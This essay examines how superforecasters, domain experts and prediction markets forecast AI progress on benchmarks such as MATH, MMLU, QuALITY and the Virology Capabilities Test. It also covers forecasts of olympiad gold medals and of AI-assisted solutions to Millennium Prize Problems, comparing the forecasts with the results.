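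Hypermind's crowd had until August 14 to enter its forecasts, a month after Steinhardt published his. It did well on MATH, where the result fell within its fairly narrow forecast range. On MMLU, its forecast was about 14 points too low, and the result was again far outside its distribution. Google's Flan-PaLM had reached 75.2% on MMLU by October 2022, two months after the forecasts closed.

After the first year, the crowd tripled its MATH forecast for 2023, but it adjusted more to the new scores than to the pace of improvement. The MMLU record had risen by about 18 points in a year, to 67.5%, yet the crowd expected only five more points the next year. The actual gain was nearly 19. On MATH it expected a gain of about 14 points, and the actual gain was 19. Perhaps the MATH result was shocking enough to make people rethink how language models improve, while they put the smaller surprise on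 MMLU down to bad luck.

Extrapolating the trend would not have reliably corrected the bias, because on MATH it gave a forecast about 15 points too high. Steinhardt did better by asking where the next improvements would come from and how much each would raise scores. When he reviewed his reasoning in 2023, he found that most of the improvements he had listed had happened, though he had expected only some of them to. He had also forgotten that bigger models usually train on more data.

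There are three reasons not to exaggerate his success. He made only two forecasts, he had seen the Metaculus median before he finished them, and his MATH forecast looked as good as it did partly because of a ruling about eligibility. The OpenAI researchers had also found a better way than voting to choose among the model's answers, which added about ten points but relied on training data that the contest's rules excluded. If it had counted, the record would have been around 80%, and he would have been too low on both benchmarks, though still well within his range.

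Still, Steinhardt and Metaculus came close only a year after nearly everyone had been far too low. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that good forecasters are unwilling to predict rapid change in AI. It fits better with the idea that forecasters misunderstood how language models improve, and that some corrected this faster than others. The Metaculus question had one advantage over Hypermind's, because it opened on July 4, 2022, four days after Minerva appeared. Forecasters could therefore start from the new record, without an old forecast to defend or set aside.

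Neither benchmark is now much use for comparing leading models. A score of 89.8% on MMLU corresponds to expert performance in every subject. GPT-4 came within about three points of that in 2023, and the best models have since passed it. On MATH, where computer science undergraduates had scored between 40% and 90%, OpenAI's o1 reached about 95% in September 2024. *MATH 500* (2026), a page by the testing company Vals AI, lists scores on 500 of the problems. Google's Gemini 3 Pro is first at 96.4%, and models from two other companies are within half a point of it. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

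## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Anyone could enter the 2021 contest, so its results are weak evidence about superforecasters. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute began a better test, asking superforecasters and domain experts to predict the record scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks for 2024. Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters expected less than the experts.

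### Participants and payments

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and was mainly about threats to humanity's survival. In Rodriguez and Harris' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), an interview with the institute's research director, Karger recalls that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of such risks. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for a long time, so the organizers also asked about the next few years. So far, forecasters' accuracy on these short-run questions has not correlated significantly with their estimates of the long-run risks. There were 59 questions, or 172 by the institute's later count, which presumably treats each date as a separate question. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 were known.

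The 169 participants were split almost evenly between superforecasters and experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts give 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The second count is probably right, because 78 superforecasters answered a survey after the tournament. That would be nearly all of 80, even though 19% of the superforecasters had dropped out.

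As Clancy describes in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams of either superforecasters or experts. Later the organizers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and after a second round of debate everyone submitted individual forecasts again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

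Besides paying for accuracy, the Forecasting Research Institute offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and correctly predicted other participants' forecasts, according to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). The prediction requirement let the organizers reward careful work on questions that would stay open for decades.

Few people changed their minds, despite financial incentives. Karger and colleagues report that four months of discussion hardly moved either side toward the other. In comments on the announcement, participants blamed dropouts, slow replies and teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. During the tournament, the spread of superforecasters' estimates for when an advanced AI system would arrive shrank by 38%, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%.

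The experts were an unusual sample. About half of them dropped out, and 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Many effective altruists worry about AI, so some experts may have joined already expecting fast progress. Few of the experts specialized in AI. Hadshar lists two long-run AI questions that only five and nine AI experts answered, compared with about thirty superforecasters each. If similar numbers answered the benchmark questions, one or two bold experts could have shifted the group's forecast considerably.

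### Forecasts for three tests of language models

Besides MATH and MMLU, participants forecast the record score on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. Its four-option multiple-choice questions are about passages several thousand words long. People who had read the whole passage wrote the questions. A hard subset contains the questions that other people mostly got wrong when they only had time to skim the passage.

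Some forecasting questions about QuALITY use an "SAT-style" score, which subtracts a third of a point for every wrong answer. Random guessing then scores zero on average, because it gets three answers wrong for every one right. A system that gets 80% of the questions right and 20% wrong scores 73.3%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had put on the results:

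| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

With the question about olympiad gold included, superforecasters gave the results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

The institute describes these as probabilities of the "achieved outcomes". This most naturally means a score at least as high as the one AI reached, since hardly anyone would give 9% to one exact score. On that reading, the MMLU result fell at about the 93rd percentile of the superforecasters' forecast and the 75th percentile of the experts'. The experts did quite well on QuALITY, where the result fell at about the 57th percentile of their forecast.

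A group figure can understate how surprised a typical member was. According to Steinhardt, the AI experts' forecast for MATH in 2024 had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. Barnett's *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (2021), a question on Metaculus, resolved at 94.8%. A forecaster with those percentiles would have put the chance of a score at least that high at slightly more than 5%, but the institute's group figure for experts is 21.4%.

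The institute may have averaged the probabilities of people who disagreed sharply. If seven of nine experts gave the result a 5% chance and two gave it 80%, the average would be about 22%. The institute may also have counted a lower record than Metaculus did, since the record depends on which rules apply. In August 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4 had scored 84.3% on MATH with a tool for running code, when the record under Steinhardt's no-calculator rule was 69.6%.

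### Steinhardt's early verdict

Steinhardt reviewed the tournament's forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), long before the 2024 results were known. He thought the clearest sign of a bad forecast was that AI had already passed it. He considered a forecast probably bad if current trends would make it far too high or too low, and arguably bad if it differed greatly from the latest Metaculus forecast, which was made with an extra year of information.

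He relied mainly on the comparison with Metaculus. A result should exceed a forecast's 95th percentile only 5% of the time, but the Metaculus forecast of August 2023 implied much higher chances:

| Group whose 95th percentile the 2024 record might exceed | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |

On MMLU, the Metaculus crowd's middle estimate was now a score that superforecasters had considered almost the highest plausible. Steinhardt judged that the AI experts had done better, even though their forecasts covered a narrower range. His own MATH forecast had nearly the same median as theirs, 80.7%, but a 95th percentile of 97.5%. Metaculus gave a 7% chance of a score above that. He thought his advantage came from having practiced calibration more.

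Hindsight explains part of the gap in the table. GPT-4 came out between the tournament and Steinhardt's review, and even a sensible forecast from 2022 could look too low after that. But the final result on MATH supports his view. The experts' 95th percentile was a score of 95%, and Metaculus gave a 10% chance that the result would fall between the superforecasters' 95th percentile and that score. A range with a 10% chance is almost certainly wider than 0.2 points, so the final score of 94.8% was almost certainly above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, though just below the experts'.

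*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites Steinhardt's work as showing that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year while superforecasters had not. That goes beyond his evidence, because he compared informal impressions of researchers in the first year with tournament forecasts in the second. His first-year results for forecasters came from Hypermind's open crowd, so they can't be used to tell whether superforecasters improved.

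The superforecasters' first-stage forecast for MATH was much lower than their final one, with a 95th percentile of only 55% for 2024. The median date of the first-stage forecasts was in July, after Minerva had scored 50.3%. Anyone who knew about Minerva would have had to be nearly certain that scores would rise by less than five points in the next two and a half years, so most superforecasters had presumably missed the news. Steinhardt suggested that they might have run out of time, and that experts might have looked better partly because they heard about Minerva sooner.

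If the superforecasters were starting from the previous record of 6.9%, a 95th percentile of 55% allowed for a rise of 48 points, which is very far from expecting no change. Steinhardt still considered it a sign of poor intuitions, because Minerva had already achieved most of that rise. But his judgment combined two different failures, not having heard about a result and thinking it nearly impossible. The superforecasters raised their forecasts substantially by the final stage, in October, and after that, not knowing about Minerva was no longer much of an excuse.

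On MMLU, the forecasters also lacked secret information. One participant had learned GPT-4's unpublished score, so they did not answer that question. The others were predicting a record that OpenAI could already beat, without knowing the model existed.

### The arguments behind the numbers

Some participants had studied the earlier misses. In a rationale on MATH that Steinhardt quotes, one participant recalled how badly Hypermind's crowd had underestimated the 2022 result and concluded, "So I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!"

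Participants were also familiar with the general case for rapid progress. Hadshar quotes one team's rationale that AI research showed "no clear signs of it slowing down anytime soon". Another team pointed to the impressive state of language models as a reason to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a person's, in the near future. Others replied that such arguments put too much weight on the recent past. They also doubted that making models larger would keep paying off, in which case progress would have to wait for new breakthroughs. (The list of reasons for expecting a delay also includes the possibility that we live in a simulation in which AGI cannot be built.)

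These rationales mostly concern distant events and don't show how anyone arrived at a particular score for 2024, but they suggest that many low forecasts were deliberate. A forecaster who thought the recent trend was a temporary burst would have reason to predict less progress than the trend implied, and would have applied the same discount to MATH and MMLU.

Forecasts of spending are more informative, because spending drives progress on many tests at once. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's numbers with those of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI:

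| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest AI training experiment | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91.4% | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% |

The tournament's cost figures are forecasts for the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's is an estimate of spending at the time. Superforecasters expected the most expensive experiment of 2024 to cost little more than half of what Epoch AI estimated developers were already spending. Spending that grows 11% a year takes almost seven years to double, compared with less than two and a half years at 34%, the low end of Epoch AI's range.

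Someone who expected spending to grow that slowly could reasonably expect test scores to rise slowly too. The experts' growth forecasts were not much better, but about a third of the experts on these questions specialized neither in AI nor in existential risk generally, so the figures may understate what AI specialists expected. Growth has to slow eventually because AI companies can't spend more than the whole economy produces, so a low growth rate is easier to defend over several decades than over the two years after the tournament.

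Superforecasters also expected advanced AI later than AI experts did, but the gap depended heavily on the question. One question asked when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test against skilled questioners, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in about 100 hours of play. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among AI experts. Another asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the five AI experts who answered gave it 9%.

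The survey after the tournament suggests that superforecasters' AGI forecasts were not very stable. Only about 26% of them gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, yet about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within 50 years, or by the end of 2072. The two extra years are unlikely to explain the difference. A low forecast for a distant event may partly reflect how the question was worded. This is one reason to put more weight on the benchmark forecasts, which can be compared with actual scores.

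### Two simple rules

Across the resolved questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

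The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants with two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extrapolated the current trend. Individual participants failed to beat either rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly. Some of the resolved questions, for example, were about nuclear weapons and bioweapons, where it is usually correct to predict that nothing dramatic will happen within two years.

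Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

Medians help most when forecasters err in different directions. Suppose three forecasters predict scores of 20%, 45% and 70%, and the result is 50%. Their errors average about 18 points, but their median is off by only 5. Now suppose they predict 55%, 65% and 75%, and the result is 95%. Their errors average 30 points, and their median is also off by 30. Pooling forecasts therefore does little to reduce error when nearly everyone expects too little progress, as they did on the MATH benchmark.

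The institute's comparison combines all subjects, and rules that predict well on nuclear weapons may predict badly on AI. Both rules can be tested on the MATH benchmark using published records. The record score rose from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022. The table extends that rise to the end of 2024 and compares the forecasts with Metaculus' result of 94.8%.

| Forecast for the end of 2024 | Score | Error |
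|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 44.5 points too low |
| AI experts' median | 80% | 14.8 points too low |
| Trend in log-odds | 99.5% | 4.7 points too high |
| Trend in percentage points, stopped at 100% | 100% | 5.2 points too high |

Predicting no change failed badly here and also fell well short on MMLU. The MMLU record was 75.2% when the tournament closed, and GPT-4 raised it to 86.4% the following March, so a forecast of no change would have been at least 11 points too low.

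Trend extrapolation did much better on MATH, partly because the scale ends at 100%. Measured in log-odds, the record rose only a little over half as far as the trend implied, but near the top of the scale even a large overestimate in log-odds is only a few percentage points. The choice of dates affects the result even more. A forecaster who checked the record the day before Google announced Minerva would have seen no improvement in over a year, and both rules would have predicted 6.9%. Superforecasters who missed the announcement could have extrapolated the trend faithfully and still been almost 88 points too low.

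### Too much change in climate technology

Both groups made the opposite error about two climate technologies. Green hydrogen is hydrogen that producers make with renewable electricity, usually by splitting water. Direct air capture uses machines to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. The forecasts were for 2024:

| | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
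| Carbon dioxide captured from air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Superforecasters' hydrogen forecasts were $3 too low, and experts' were $4 too low. Superforecasters expected 32 times as much carbon capture as occurred, and experts expected 60 times as much. Unless the carbon capture industry had shrunk since 2022, a forecast of no change would have been off by at most 0.01 million tonnes, far less than either group's error.

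On both climate technologies, as on the AI tests, superforecasters expected less progress than experts. Their caution made their forecasts more accurate for climate technology but less accurate for AI. People who discount predictions of rapid progress in any field would be expected to show this pattern, whereas ignorance of AI alone would not explain why the same difference appeared for hydrogen. Still, there were only two climate questions, and the difference could have arisen because clean energy experts were too optimistic about their own field. The superforecasters also expected these technologies to make some progress. Their carbon capture forecast required the industry to add capacity equal to 31 times its actual 2024 output in a little over two years.

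## Dates for olympiad gold and for solving open mathematical problems

The XPT's participants also forecast when AI would first reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that domain experts gave an 8.6% chance of this happening by July 2025, while superforecasters gave 2.3%. A low percentile for a date means that the event came sooner than forecasters expected. The gold came at about the 2nd percentile of the superforecasters' dates, so it surprised them more than any of the tournament's three benchmark results.

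Scores on the MATH benchmark were an uncertain guide to how AI would perform at the olympiad. Olympiad contestants get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day, and must prove their answers. The voting that raised Minerva's MATH score works when many attempts can agree on a number, but not when each attempt produces a different proof. A superforecaster who knew all about Minerva in 2022 could still have doubted that AI would write olympiad-standard proofs within three years.

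### Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet

Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had already forecast the same event. They disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, and in November 2021 they looked for a near-term event to which they gave different odds. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records their forecasts. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI system built before the contest would win gold at one of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave about a 20% chance of a bronze or silver medal, and a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, from any of those years.

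Christiano reached these figures by looking up old problems and medal thresholds. He thought the hardest problems were very hard for machines, but gold depends more on luck, because four solved problems are sometimes enough, some types of problem can be solved by mechanical methods, and AI would have four chances at an easy year. He wrote that there was essentially no trend to extrapolate and that few people had invested in theorem proving. His forecast therefore rested on his judgment of how hard the problems were, with hardly any test scores to support it.

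Most readers of the post were more optimistic. One commenter gave 30%. Another, who had won a silver medal at the olympiad and served on the jury of a harder competition, thought Christiano had underrated the chance of gold relative to the chance of solving the hardest problem, because existing programs could probably already solve most of the geometry. Another reader set up a Manifold market on the bet, and a trader there reported pushing the price down from 58% to 40%.

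| Forecast of gold by 2025 | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| XPT domain experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |
| Manifold, after the trade | 40% | 0.36 |

The superforecasters' figure was less than a third of Christiano's, although he had taken the skeptical side of the bet and they made their final forecasts months later, after Minerva came out. The 2022 olympiad was over by then, which left one fewer contest in which an AI could win gold, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

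In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its systems had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Traders on Manifold seem to have reacted strongly. Comments from around that time on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* are marked +20% and +30%, while an earlier comment about Minerva's surprising 2022 result on the MATH benchmark has no mark. These marks track the market price only roughly. Still, it would make sense for the silver-medal result to move traders more than Minerva's did, since it came from the same contest and was much closer to gold.

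### The results of July 2025

An experimental OpenAI model earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 olympiad without external aids (Scientific American, *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*). Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think also scored gold, with 35 points out of 42 (AI Forecast Ledger, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026).

Whether this settled the bet depended on its conditions. The Manifold market required a system to finish each day's problems within the contestants' four and a half hours, and translating the problems into a formal language could not make them easier. Some of that year's other systems would have struggled to meet these rules. The start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the six problems and ByteDance solved four, but Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* notes that the questions had to suit the models' limited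 language and that the models still needed days.

The probability on Manifold jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and the market later resolved "yes" with Christiano's agreement. The IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed test on which Christiano and Yudkowsky had modeled their bet, was stricter because it also required developers to release the AI publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky had called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and had forecast only that the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025.

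By the time of the contest, gold was no longer a remote possibility. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* reports that models already on sale did fairly well on the same problems. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved one medium-difficulty problem when allowed to submit the best of four attempts, and earned substantial partial credit on two easier ones. Epoch AI concluded that the gold medal realized an already latent ability. The 2.3% forecast therefore went wrong because of three years of progress that superforecasters had thought unlikely, and luck at the July contest played little part.

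### What one outcome says about a 2% forecast

Christiano worked out in advance how much the bet's outcome should change someone's trust in each forecaster. Yudkowsky's probability of gold was twice Christiano's, so if an AI won gold, someone who had trusted them equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano gave a 92% chance that no AI would win gold and Yudkowsky gave 84%, so if none had, the same person should have trusted Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky. Christiano later moved this rule to a footnote because neither of them had thought about the olympiad very carefully. By the same arithmetic, the gold medal favored the XPT's experts over its superforecasters by a factor of 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7.

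The calculation compares two forecasters, and it can also test a single forecaster for bias. Suppose that before the contest you thought there was a 90% chance that superforecasters' odds on AI were sound, and a 10% chance that AI results they consider unlikely happen 30% of the time.

| Forecast | Suspicion if the event happens | Suspicion if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 59% | 7% |
| 10% | 25% | 8% |

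For the first cell, the probability that the odds were sound and the event happened is 0.9 × 0.023 = 0.0207. The probability that the odds were unsound and the event happened is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, which is 59% of the total. A single miss at 2.3% should therefore lower your confidence in the odds a lot, while a miss at 10% should make you somewhat more wary. If the event doesn't happen, you learn almost nothing about whether the odds were sound.

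The result depends on the invented figures of 10% and 30%, and it assumes you chose the question before you knew the answer. The olympiad question partly meets this condition, since the organizers fixed it in 2022. But it was one of many questions in the tournament, and people cite it so often because the forecast failed.

### Forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of the hardest unsolved problems in mathematics and offered $1 million for each. By the summer of 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. The LEAP survey asked its panel whether AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, another.

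Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the answers of 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, collected between August 18 and September 15, 2025:

| Deadline (end of year) | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% | 9% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% | 19% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% | 46% |

Superforecasters gave much the same answers. Their median for 2030 was 20.5%, compared with 20.4% for experts, according to the institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The gap between the two groups in the 2022 tournament had disappeared on this question. Experts differed far more among themselves than the two groups differed from each other, and the most optimistic tenth of experts gave at least 65% for 2030.

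The last column of the table extrapolates from the past rate of solutions, which was one in the 25 years since the institute drew up its list of problems. If solutions keep arriving at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more within t years is 1 − e^(−t/25). The median expert's forecasts through 2030 almost match this formula, which does not take AI into account. Only the forecast for 2040 is clearly higher.

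The match may be a coincidence, because the experts were forecasting solutions that involve AI and the formula counts solutions of any kind. But many of the experts with low forecasts mentioned that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years. Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who also works on LEAP, preferred an even lower rate. He said in the interview that the problems had been around for roughly a century on average and only one had been solved. However, the list included only problems that were still unsolved in 2000, so none of them could have been solved in the decades before that, and counting those decades makes progress look slower than it was.

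Other forecasters had answered similar questions:

- In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem "like a Millennium problem" was about 2054.
- On Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), 14 forecasters had a median of December 2033 and gave 39% to a date before 2030. The AI had to work independently, and a peer-reviewed journal had to publish the proof.
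- On Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, 182 forecasters gave 58% in early 2025. A solution by people alone would presumably count.
- Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined LEAP in August 2025, gave 7% for the end of 2027.

The researchers' date of 2054 is much later than LEAP's forecasts imply, since the median LEAP expert gave 60% for 2040. Part of the gap may come from the wording. LEAP's question counted help from AI, while the survey, as Todd describes it, was about AI solving a problem. "Like a Millennium problem" could also cover other famous problems, in which case AI may have passed the milestone as early as May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry.

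The 58% forecast is the outlier. At the historical rate, the chance of a solution in the three years from early 2025 was about 11%, so the crowd must have expected something to change. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Traders and hobbyists may have taken this more seriously than the LEAP panel did. Todd recounts that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also predicted rapid progress of this kind, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

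### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

AI solved the first of these problems less than a year after the LEAP survey closed. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest, which forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches while its energy stays finite.

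OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company reached its result. Its researchers had been training a new model since August 28. On September 1 they heard rumors that others had solved two Millennium problems, and they set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. About 100 agents first took roughly 50 hours to settle a related question about fluids without viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and shared the best ideas among the groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished some 88 hours after the start. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

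The second solution, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, followed on November 20. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. Also on November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes.

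Between the two events, superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to Williams. If they answered after OpenAI's announcement, fewer than four months of the year were left, so their forecast implies a rate of more than 25% a year, compared with about 4% in the 2025 survey. They had revised their view of AI a great deal, but their forecast was still too low. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and prediction markets also gave low odds.

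### LEAP may still resolve "no" for 2027

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) count the answer to the LEAP question as "yes" only if the Clay Institute credibly reports a solution found by AI, or by people who testify that AI helped them substantially. Five mathematicians in the field then judge whether the help was substantial. A majority must agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI. If the institute reports nothing by the deadline, the answer is "no".

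Mayland found that the institute recognizes a solution only when a suitable outlet has published it, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. The prize for the Poincaré conjecture came more than seven years after publication. Under these rules, a solution had to appear by the end of 2025 to count for 2027. For this reason alone, Mayland gave a 2% probability for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the panel's median, and 80% for 2040.

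The institute can't award a prize for either of the two 2026 solutions before the fall of 2028. But the LEAP terms require only credible reports of a solution, not a prize, so an early statement from the institute might be enough. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize money, so it is unclear what the institute will say about the proof.

An expert could therefore have given a low forecast for 2027 either because they thought AI was nowhere near such a result or because they accounted for the two-year wait in the rules. The median of 10% suggests that many experts ignored the wait or thought the question would resolve without it, because anyone who took it literally would have said 1% or 2%. If the question resolves "no", every expert who gave a low forecast will get a good Brier score, including those who were badly wrong about AI.

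The forecast for 2030 is a better test of what people believed, because solutions published as late as 2028 could still count. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a solution, and two appeared within 15 months. By the reasoning in the earlier table, the occurrence of one event given a 20% chance is weak evidence against the panel. The early date strengthens that evidence, since the experts presumably assigned most of the 20% to later years.

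The judges' third criterion could also be disputed. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, a judge might argue that people could have proved the hypothesis without Claude, though the criterion is about the AI's part in a particular solution and the two proofs may have little in common. The Navier–Stokes proof seems more likely to meet the criterion. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes it as the joint output of mathematicians and AI models, which the LEAP terms allow.

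### Test scores or new insight

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the written reasons that LEAP's members gave for high and low forecasts. Many with high forecasts pointed to the olympiad gold medals and to fast-rising scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, and expected the improvement to continue. They added that AI can learn mathematics more easily because computers can check the work.

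Those with low forecasts mostly accepted the scores but denied that they were relevant. One of them, a mathematician, wrote that gifted students can solve olympiad problems in an afternoon with known techniques, whereas someone can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem. Others expected a solution to require "deep conceptual breakthroughs" or an entirely new kind of AI. AI was also solving fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, which supported the low forecasts.

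Todd names the same two errors in his own forecast. He didn't expect FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, and he thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new idea. A forecaster who made only the second error would have predicted the benchmark scores correctly but still given a low chance of Navier–Stokes being solved.

The argument from insight was respectable. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that a proof needs a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between two old ones. They may well be right. Alpöge tried to turn the Lean proof into readable text, but the result ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Nobody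 can say how many new ideas the proof contains until mathematicians have digested it. The forecasters who trusted the test scores came closer whether the problem needed less insight than people thought or AI supplied the insight.

Some of the best forecasts relied little on either argument. Hassabis's statement influenced Mayland's 40% the most, and Mayland spent much of his effort deciding whether the head of an AI company was reliable or was promoting his business. He had expected the other panelists to give the statement more weight, and supposed that some had never seen it. Most forecasters who gave low probabilities either didn't mention it or dismissed it as corporate talk, and one cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems. Hassabis had named a period of up to a year and a half, and a rival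 company produced the first solution after about twenty months.

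## Forecasts of AI performance on virology tests

A 2025 study of biological risk asked participants when AI would match a team of top virologists on a particular test. No AI scores on that test were public, whereas forecasters who predicted scores on the MATH benchmark had a published record to start from, even if some of them missed it. Most participants in the 2025 study expected AI to match the virologists after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed.

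### The survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* draws on forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks. Most had doctorates, and 27 of the 46 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute recruited some experts through workshops on AI and biosecurity but did not otherwise select for knowledge of AI, so "expert" means something different here than in the MATH forecasts.

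Participants first gave the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave it again for each of thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a particular level of ability by early 2026. They also forecast when AI would reach these levels and how much various safeguards would reduce the risk.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

One of the scenarios concerned the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark from the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio. Its 322 questions, many with images, cover practical problems in virology laboratories, such as working out why an experiment failed. SecureBio left out openly hazardous material. The test's designers wanted questions that nobody could answer by searching the internet, as Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Many of the questions depend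 on tacit knowledge, which scientists usually pick up by working alongside others.

Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. With five statements, a random guess would be right about once in 32 tries.

Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Images don't seem to explain the low score, because the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer AI model, gives an expert score of 21.1% on the questions without them. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, about twice the virologists' average, and outscored 94% of them.

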